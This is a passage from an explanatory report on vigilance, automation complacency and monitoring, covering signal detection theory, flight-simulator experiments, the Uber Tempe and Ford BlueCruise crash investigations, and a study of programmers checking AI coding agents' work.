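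Mackworth's observers missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, and 26 to 28 percent in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on visual attention from Mackworth's work. Later studies found much the same pattern of a steep early fall followed by a slower one, according to a review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. But the curve is a group average that few individuals follow closely, so a manager can't use it to predict when a particular operator will start missing things.

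### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Someone who misses a double jump may have been unable to tell it from an ordinary one, or may have half-noticed it and decided not to press the key. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence for a signal, and that the amount varies at random. Double jumps usually give more than ordinary steps, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal. An observer who raises the criterion misses more signals but gives fewer false alarms.

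The criterion that gives the fewest errors in total depends on how rare signals are:

criterion = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the chance that an event is a signal, and the criterion is in standard deviations above the average non-signal. The table uses a sensitivity of 3 throughout, so the observer can tell signals from non-signals equally well in every row.

| How often an event is a signal | Best criterion | Signals missed | False alarms per 10,000 non-signals |
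|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.50 | 7% | 668 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.23 | 22% | 128 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.03 | 51% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.80 | 79% | 0.7 |

The observer in the last row makes as few errors as possible, yet misses four signals in five. Mackworth's double jumps came about once in 150 steps. At that rate, this observer would miss more than half of them. Mackworth's real observers missed about a quarter, so they either saw the jumps more clearly or were more willing to report a jump they were unsure of.

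The formula weights a miss and a false alarm equally, though they are seldom equally bad. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best criterion for a one-in-100 signal would drop back to 1.5. The observer would then miss only 7 percent of signals but raise about seven false alarms for every signal caught, a rate few control-room staff would tolerate for long.

People do shift their criterion in this direction. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, described in Klein and Feltmate's review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to spot any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows containing a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When targets were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Both rates also tended to fall during the session, while sensitivity stayed the same. Craig,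 who reanalysed 30 published studies, thought that people start a watch expecting too many signals and gradually bring their reports into line with the true rate.

Sensitivity may also fall during a watch, but this is less certain. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues later objected that this could be an artefact. An observer who raises no false alarms in the first half-hour can't raise fewer in the second, so if they become more cautious, only their hits fall, and the formulas count the change as lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but don't think it justifies rejecting every finding of lost sensitivity.

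Newer methods also identify lapses, periods when the observer isn't attending at all. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one analysis found lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses over time, while later studies using the same method confirmed only the increases in criterion and lapses. Lapses matter for layout because a bigger or brighter display raises sensitivity but does little for someone who is looking elsewhere.

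### Exhaustion, boredom or good sense

One explanation of the decrement is that watching takes effort and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured observers' workload and stress and favored this explanation in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Performance also tends to fall faster on harder tasks and after lost sleep.

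The opposite explanation is that watching is too easy, so the observer gets bored, works on automatic and starts thinking about something else. Two findings support this. People sometimes do worse on an undemanding task alone than when they also have a second one, and they report more stray thoughts as a session goes on. One study found that performance declined over time under low and high mental load but not in between. That would fit both explanations, though Hemmerich and colleagues note that the result doesn't always replicate.

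Another possibility is that the observer is behaving reasonably. Someone who has learned that signals are rare has good reason to require stronger evidence before reporting one, and to weigh the small benefit of looking again against other uses of their attention. This explains the fall in false alarms better than exhaustion does, but it does not explain the effect of lost sleep as easily.

The designer's best response depends on which of these explanations is correct. Exhausted observers need rest, bored ones need more to do, and those who have adjusted to signals being rare need more of them. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (September 2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still described the cause as an open question. Klein and Feltmate expect that several causes operate at once, to different degrees in different jobs.

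Some researchers doubt that the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters produce it by giving a pointless watch to people who have no stake in the result. A study of mammogram readers supports him, since their ability to spot signs of cancer did not decline as they worked. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which detection did decline. Reading mammograms is also unusually engaging for a watching job, because each image is new, the reader has to reach a decision on it, and a missed cancer may be fatal.

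Signals are also more frequent in laboratory tests, which makes watching easier. Mackworth's observers had 24 an hour, whereas an operator on a ship with dynamic positioning might see one loss of position in 16 years.

### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to such rare failures in a 1996 experiment in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. One group steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation handled the engine gauges. A second group watched only the automated gauges, and a third watched a much simpler display for a single change.

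Most of the people with a single task caught the failure. Only about half of those with the full set of flight tasks did, and fewer when the failure came late in the session. These shares are rough because each person gave only one yes-or-no result. Still, people missed the failure even though they had been watching for half an hour at most and knew that watching the gauges was part of the job.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

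On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, much as a driver must at Level 2. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, gives this timeline.

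| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | |
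| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds it can no longer steer round her, and holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

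Uber's engineers had added the one-second hold because they worried about the car braking hard for hazards that weren't there. In signal detection terms, they gave the software a high criterion and relied on the operator to catch what it missed. But she got no warning when the hold began. About 19 minutes earlier, when an alarm sounded because the system was disengaging, she had taken the wheel within three seconds. This time the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the impact.

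An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the woman in the next lane and nothing blocking the view. Full braking at any point in the following 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car short of her.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who could make notes with a touch or two on a tablet mounted in the middle of the dashboard. This let the company run more cars, but the only person watching the road now sometimes had to look away from it.

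The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Cabin video showed her looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road as the crash.

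The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, which it traced to the company's safety culture. Supervisors could have watched the cabin video but rarely did. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones and dismissed nine of them.

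Vigilance research explains only part of this. The show was already playing when the car reached the public road, so she had chosen not to watch the road, whereas the attention of Mackworth's observers faded during their watch. The rarity of failures probably made that choice easier, since she had ridden the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and nothing had gone wrong during the 26.5 seconds.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Without this automatic safeguard, Uber relied more heavily on the operator's attention.

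### Shorter watches and a second person

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline in people's ability to detect signals during a watch, while urging them to concentrate had no effect. In a later experiment, observers interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes lost much less of this ability than those who watched without a break.

At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber let its operators drive for ten hours, with a compulsory break after four and a half. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it limited them to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Mackworth's whole test also lasted two hours, and most of the decline in detection came in the first half-hour. Shorter shifts would not have prevented the crash, because the operator had been on the road for only 39 minutes and the investigators found no sign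 of fatigue.

Uber also brought back the second person and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed both changes, but it had no trial comparing one operator with two. A second person helps less than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest, because hours of watching the same car drive well can make both people less alert. The clearer benefit is that the driver no longer has to take notes and is less likely to watch television with a colleague present.

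### Planted signals and spells of manual control

If rarity raises the criterion, a supervisor can lower it by adding test signals. Airport X-ray machines already do this by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. Adding nine test signals to every thousand events would raise the signal rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. In the table above, that cuts the share of missed signals from 79 to 51 percent but multiplies false alarms by about 17.

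Test signals also let the supervisor tell observers how well they are doing, because the supervisor knows the right answers. Feedback reduced the decrement in Mackworth's experiments. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) also found that feedback helps, though how much depends on the observer's cognitive ability.

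Planting signals works best when the possible signals are well known, as with knives and guns. Uber could not have planted the Tempe failure without first knowing that its software kept discarding its record of where the woman had been. A company also cannot stage pedestrians on a public road, so Uber's operators practised with motorised dummies on a closed course.

The other approach is to hand the task back to the person temporarily. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while automation ran the engine display, in three 30-minute sessions. For the first 40 minutes, every group missed most of the automation's failures. Then one group took over the engine display for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only those who had been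 monitoring badly took over. After the automation resumed control, both groups caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken over the task.

This is better evidence than there is for a second person, since it comes from an experiment that had control groups and measured how many failures people caught, which is what the designer cares about. The experiment does not show why the method worked. Ten minutes of manual work may have refreshed people's attention, taught them what a fault looks like, or reminded them that faults happen. Bainbridge's suggestion of a period of manual control in every shift relies on much the same effect, but the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it can't show how often an operator would need to repeat the exercise over months of work.

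Handing all the poorly monitored tasks back to people at once would defeat the purpose of automating them, and some tasks are unsafe to hand back at all. It is easy to hand back the monitoring of an engine display in a simulator for ten minutes. It is not easy to hand back control of a ship while it holds position beside a platform, though its operators could take over when it was well clear of anything it could hit.

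## Why do people rely on automation when it is wrong, and does moving the display help?

Ten minutes of manual work helped people catch the automation's failures, perhaps because it got them to look at the engine display again. Psychologists have two terms for relying too heavily on a machine. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, so that failures go unnoticed, as when an operator rarely looks at a gauge because a computer monitors it. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. An operator shows it by reading a gauge, seeing that it contradicts the computer's advice and following the advice anyway.

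People rely on automation when it is wrong partly because of how they divide their attention. Someone with several jobs to do has to choose where to look, and can easily stop checking a machine that has worked so far. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some people a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a simulated flight task. Those people missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored better.

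### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the two classic experiments on complacency, which tested 40 people. In the first, described in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four engine gauges.

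A gauge's pointer shifted from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For some people, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5 percent) or 9 of 16 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The researchers expected constant reliability to make people complacent, an idea they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that routine then reinforces the view.

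The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In each of the 11 blocks after that, people with varying automation caught significantly more of the faults the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but still didn't catch up, although both groups had done the task equally well by hand in practice.

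In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore appeared only when other tasks competed for attention, which fits Molloy and Parasuraman's later finding that people with a full set of flight tasks were more likely to miss a single failure.

A larger replication, *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007), tested 80 non-pilots for an hour each and found a smaller difference. They caught 40.9 percent of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed at 87.5 percent, and 59.1 percent when its reliability alternated. Half had trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60, but their detection rates did not differ significantly (49.1 and 50.8 percent). Singh and colleagues also cite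 an earlier study in which longer practice at doing the tasks by hand did not reduce complacency.

In the replication, people supervised the alternating automation better than the steady automation, but more faults got past the person and machine together, so the result is not a reason to make automation erratic. The steady automation caught 87.5 percent of the faults itself, and the faults that people caught raised the total to about 93 percent. The alternating automation caught about 72 percent on average, and if people caught 59.1 percent of the rest in every block, the total was about 88 percent.

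### Moving the automated display

In the early experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, so people might have missed the faults simply because the gauges were out of their line of sight. Singh et al. tested this by putting the gauges in the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the same three tasks in four 30-minute sessions over two days. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5 percent for six of them and alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent for the other six.

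Much as before, people were poor at catching failures when the automation's reliability was constant, but not when it varied. No one had neglected the gauges to do better at the other tasks, or traded accuracy for speed. An earlier study described by Singh, Singh and Saha had gone further by laying the gauges over the joystick task, and it also found that location was not the main influence.

The experiment tested twelve people, which is enough to show that central placement does not eliminate complacency but too few to show that it has no benefit. It had no group with the gauges at the edge, so comparing the two positions requires using people from earlier studies. In the 80-person replication, people's average detection rates had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. With that much variation, two groups of six have an 80 percent chance of revealing a difference only if it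 is about 38 points or more. Detecting a 10-point gain from a better position would take about 70 people in each group.

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* (1997) describes an experiment in which 11 qualified pilots steered, watched aircraft systems and picked out targets. When the computer took over picking out targets, the target display moved near the systems display, far from it, or to a neutral position. The two displays had similar functions, so the researchers expected the near position to improve performance and reduce workload.

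Automating the targets helped the pilots with the rest of their work, but the near position did not bring the expected benefit. The researchers then reinterpreted the data using the proximity compatibility principle, which holds that displays should be close together when a person has to combine their information. The near position was the only one that improved both performance and workload.

This is weak evidence for grouping. With 11 pilots, three positions and several measures, one position could easily have come out ahead on two measures by chance. The researchers also settled on this interpretation only after their prediction had failed. They measured how well pilots worked while the automation was running properly, not whether pilots noticed when it went wrong.

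Hancock (2007), in *The Effects of Automation Invocation Procedure and Dynamic Display Relocation on Performance*, tested professional pilots on steering and fuel management. When the computer took over one of these tasks, the display for that task either shrank in place or shrank and moved to the edge. Pilots managed fuel better when the automated steering display was at the edge. Moving the automated fuel display made no difference to their steering. Hancock attributed this to pilots always putting steering first.

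Moving an automated task to the edge of the screen can thus help with the remaining manual work, but a failure is also easiest to overlook there. Hancock's result supports using the edge only if another person or system is checking the automated task.

The position of the display may matter less than one might expect because the faults that automation misses are rarely visible. Automation that catches 14 of 16 faults leaves two for the person in ten minutes, and each is visible for ten seconds. The gauges show a missed fault for only 20 seconds out of 600, so a person sees nothing wrong in 29 glances out of 30. If one glance is enough to spot a fault, a person has to look every ten seconds to catch them all, or 60 times to find two faults. Someone who looks every 24 seconds catches about 41 percent, roughly the rate in the replication.

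Moving the gauges to the centre makes each glance quicker but no more likely to reveal a problem, while constant attention to the joystick task improves performance on it. A signal that draws the eye when something is wrong would make most glances at the gauges unnecessary, provided that it doesn't depend on the same automation that has failed.

### When most alarms are false

Alarms can produce the opposite failure, in which people ignore a machine that is right. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks of a piece of equipment, and the alarm sounds for 99 percent of faults and in 1 percent of checks without a fault. In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and in 999 of the 99,900 checks without one. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real.

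In general, if f is the chance of a fault at each check, c the share of faults the alarm catches and a the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = (f × c) / [f × c + (1 − f) × a]

The alarm sounds for 99 percent of faults, but when an operator hears it, the chance of a real fault is only one in eleven. An operator who has checked healthy equipment ten times has some reason to be slow the eleventh time. If operators respond to only half of the alarms and can't tell real ones from false ones, they leave half of the detected faults unattended.

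The designer can make false alarms rarer by requiring more evidence before the alarm sounds, but the alarm will then miss more real events. The response criterion in vigilance theory involves the same tradeoff. The table shows one detector at three settings, with the evidence distributed as in signal detection theory.

| False alarm rate per check | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Faults missed out of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
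|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 6 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 18 | 89% |

No alarm setting is best for every system. At the strictest setting, nearly every alarm deserves a response, but the detector misses about one fault in six, and operators may come to treat silence as proof that nothing is wrong.

The position of displays probably matters more with alarms than it did in the gauge experiments, because an alarm signals when to look. If the reading that confirms or rules out the fault is beside the alarm, the operator can check each false alarm with a glance. If it is several screens away or in another room, each check takes far more effort, and the operator has a much stronger reason to stop checking.

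### Checking the work of an AI agent

Programmers who use AI agents are in much the same position as the people watching the gauges. The agent writes the code, and the programmer decides whether to accept it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had each of 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the required tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect but passed the tests.

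The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and take as long as they liked. Even so, they fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. The researchers traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks.

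| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop-off was between checking the work at all and checking something relevant to the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have exposed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

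Reviewing code differs from the gauge experiments, where one good look was enough to catch a fault, because a reviewer has to think of what might be wrong before there is anything to see. Skill therefore mattered. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

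People spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the fix, so the difference does not show that slowing people down would make them better reviewers.

People seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive. If it holds up, a single success can undo much of the extra care that follows a failure, and supervisors would find it especially hard to keep checking automation as steadily reliable as that in the gauge experiments.

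People also improved during the study, fixing 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second. By the second half, they had seen their results for the first three tasks, and several said this made them more careful. They didn't check more often, and their confidence hardly changed, but more of their checks were relevant and they were better at recognizing what the evidence meant. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

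The rates don't carry over directly to ordinary programming. A third of the tasks had a silent defect, and programmers who meet them far less often would probably check less carefully. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. The results also depended heavily on the defect, since people fixed 75 percent of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest.

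### Is complacency a cause or a label?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that complacency explains nothing because it is an everyday label that human-factors researchers treat as a scientific explanation. Defining it as overconfidence or self-satisfaction only replaces one vague word with another, and almost any missed signal can count as an example.

They have a point about the definitions. NASA's manual for coding aviation incidents described complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. The gauge experiments counted missed faults, but did not establish that anyone was satisfied.

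*The danger of losing situation awareness* repeats an older charge of circular reasoning, this time against Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, which links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness. Such explanations attribute a missed fault to lost awareness, but often the only evidence of lost awareness is that the operator missed the fault.

Moray and Inagaki made a more practical objection in 2000. Even a perfect supervisor with several displays to watch will miss some faults, because nobody can look everywhere at once. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often a person should look, given how common and how serious the faults are, and then show that people looked less often. A detection rate of 41 percent doesn't show this on its own. In both the original experiment and the replication, the researchers had told people to concentrate on steering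 and fuel, so looking at the gauges every 24 seconds may have been a reasonable way to follow the instructions.

One result in the 1992 report fits poorly with this defence. The automation consistently missed seven faults in every block for some people and two for others. A sensible supervisor should check the less reliable automation more often, because each check is more likely to find a fault, but the two subgroups didn't differ significantly. However, the whole experiment had only 24 people, and these subgroups were two parts of one group, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them.

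In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics by defending three related concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish it from performance. This answers the charge of circularity if the measurements are taken before the failure. If a record of where people were looking before a failure predicts who will miss it, then inattention is a cause of the miss, not another name for it.

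The second gauge experiment also supports their side. If the tasks compete for attention, complacency should disappear when the other tasks are removed, and it did, although the result could have been different. If complacency were only a label for missed faults, there would be no reason to expect this.

Attention is hard to measure directly. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably separated the people who fixed a silent defect from those who didn't. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing the same person across tasks. Someone who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more thorough than anyone else.

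The same researchers' interviews with 12 regular AI users suggest another problem with a single label. Some had decided not to check work that mattered little to them. One called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others had stopped checking without noticing, including one who realised only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could highlight the requirements that no test covers, though they have not tried this. Such a display might help someone who has not noticed the gap, but it would do little for someone who has decided the work is not worth checking.

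## Can a car keep its driver attentive?

Some carmakers try to keep drivers watching the road by fitting a driver monitoring system. A camera tracks where the driver is looking, and the car sounds an alert if they look away for too long. This matters most at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road throughout.

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with such a camera, and it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in separate crashes, and three people died. The main evidence on both crashes is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which includes the camera's record of where each driver was looking in the last five seconds before impact.

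### How Ford laid out BlueCruise

The camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face. Software uses the position of the eyes and head to work out which zone the driver is looking at. The zones include the windscreen, the instrument panel behind the wheel, the centre screen, the front side windows and the footwells. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. The centre screen shows the map and directions, so a driver who follows them there has to look away from the road.

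BlueCruise has two modes, and an icon on the instrument panel shows which one is on.

| | Hands-free | Hands-required |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped highways that Ford has approved | Most roads with clear lane markings |
| How the car checks the driver | Gaze | Gaze and force on the steering wheel |
| Top cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

The car can switch by itself from hands-free to hands-required mode, for example when the driver accelerates past 80 mph, and the driver then has to notice a message on the instrument panel.

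In either mode, the car alerts a driver who has looked away for five seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there, and a chime follows three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together. A driver who still doesn't look back at the road gets a continuous sound and a vibration, and then the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop. Ford designed the camera to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness.

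### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving home to Houston on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and he had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 12 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Has looked away for at least 5 seconds | Message and chime |
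| 8 | Has looked away again for at least 5 seconds | Message and chime |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Looks at the centre screen | No alert |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Looks at the road | |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Looks at the centre screen | No alert |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Looks at the road | |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Looks at the centre screen | No alert |
| 0.2 to 0 | Looks at the road | |
| 0 | Has not braked or steered | Has not braked, at 74.7 mph |

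The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The Honda's driver died.

In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the road for a total of one second. The software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each of his looks at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the maximum that US guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance, but together they left him almost no time to see the Honda.

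The NTSB also estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate includes the entire look away that set off the first alert, most of which came before the 30 seconds began. The looks away recorded within the 30 seconds add up to at least 10 seconds.

The driver was familiar with the system and had driven the car more than 11,000 miles. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice dropped out of hands-free mode, and both times he put force on the wheel within two seconds of the message.

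The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving through roadworks in Philadelphia at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. A Toyota had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help.

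| Seconds before impact | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Has looked away for at least 5 seconds | Message and chime |
| 23 | Looks ahead, according to the camera | |
| 5 to 0 | Looks ahead, according to the camera | Rates her attentive, with high confidence |
| 2.0 | Holds a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the wheel | Tracks a car that is swerving out of the lane ahead |
| 0.4 | | Detects a stationary vehicle, with confidence 0 out of 5 |
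| 0.2 to 0 | | Requests a collision warning |
| 0 | Has not braked or steered | Has not braked, at 72.4 mph |

The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars. The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. It gave the probable cause as her failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, likely by her phone. The NTSB again cited overreliance on the automation, and listed her speed and Ford's failure to limit it as contributing factors.

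The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about driver monitoring than the San Antonio crash. The driver was so drunk that she might have hit the stopped cars even in an ordinary car while watching the road, and a camera that checks only where someone is looking would not have helped. Investigators also couldn't confirm what she was doing with the phone because police couldn't download its data.

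### How short a glance counts

The five-second timer restarts whenever the camera registers a look at the road, even for a single reading of 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio driver's short looks therefore kept postponing the next alert.

A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and back for 0.5 can keep their eyes off the road for 54 seconds of every minute without triggering an alert. At 74.7 mph, the car covers about 150 metres during each look away. With the shortest glance the system accepts, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds at a time, or almost 58 seconds a minute, and the car would cover 160 metres during each one. The one exception is a driver who has had an alert while looking somewhere like the floor, who needs a longer look at the road to restart the timer. Ford described this as unusual.

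Drivers who don't expect a stopped car seldom recognise one within half a second. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second of footage to spot most of the hazards, but when only 1 percent did, they missed 57 percent. Mackworth's successors found the same effect of rarity in other monitoring jobs, and drivers meet a stationary car in a motorway lane even more rarely than 1 percent of the time.

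### A phone in the line of sight

In November 2024, investigators tested whether a Mach-E's camera could distinguish a driver looking at a phone from one looking at the road. They sat a man in a parked car, matched his posture to the in-car photograph taken two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, and asked him to look at different points.

When he looked at the top of the steering wheel, the software recorded that he was looking at the instrument panel. When he held a phone there, upright or sideways, and looked at it, the software recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera points up at the driver's face from the steering column, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software can use only the direction of the eyes, which is almost the same for a phone held there as for the road.

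The test used one man, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, but that is enough to show that the gap exists. It is not evidence that she was exploiting the gap on purpose, although the NTSB thought she was probably holding the phone there to avoid alerts.

Moving the phone into the driver's line of sight changes the layout, much like moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen. The driver's eyes point towards the road, but their attention is still elsewhere.

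### What the car left to the driver

The monitoring gaps matter because Ford relied on the driver to catch some hazards that the car would miss. BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control slows for a moving car ahead, but Ford designed it not to slow above 65 mph for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for one could cause a crash behind. The owner's manual warns that cruise control does not avoid collisions, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph threshold.

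Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that works at any speed above 3 mph. It brakes only when the combined confidence from the camera and radar is 5 out of 5, the highest level, and in Philadelphia it was 0. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems to recognise a stationary car at night when travelling at motorway speed. It also said that how it weighed false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry.

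In signal detection terms, Ford set a high criterion, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, and relied on a person to catch what the system missed. That can be sensible if the person is watching, but Ford also let the driver take both hands off the wheel and set a monitoring rule that the driver can satisfy in a fifth of a second.

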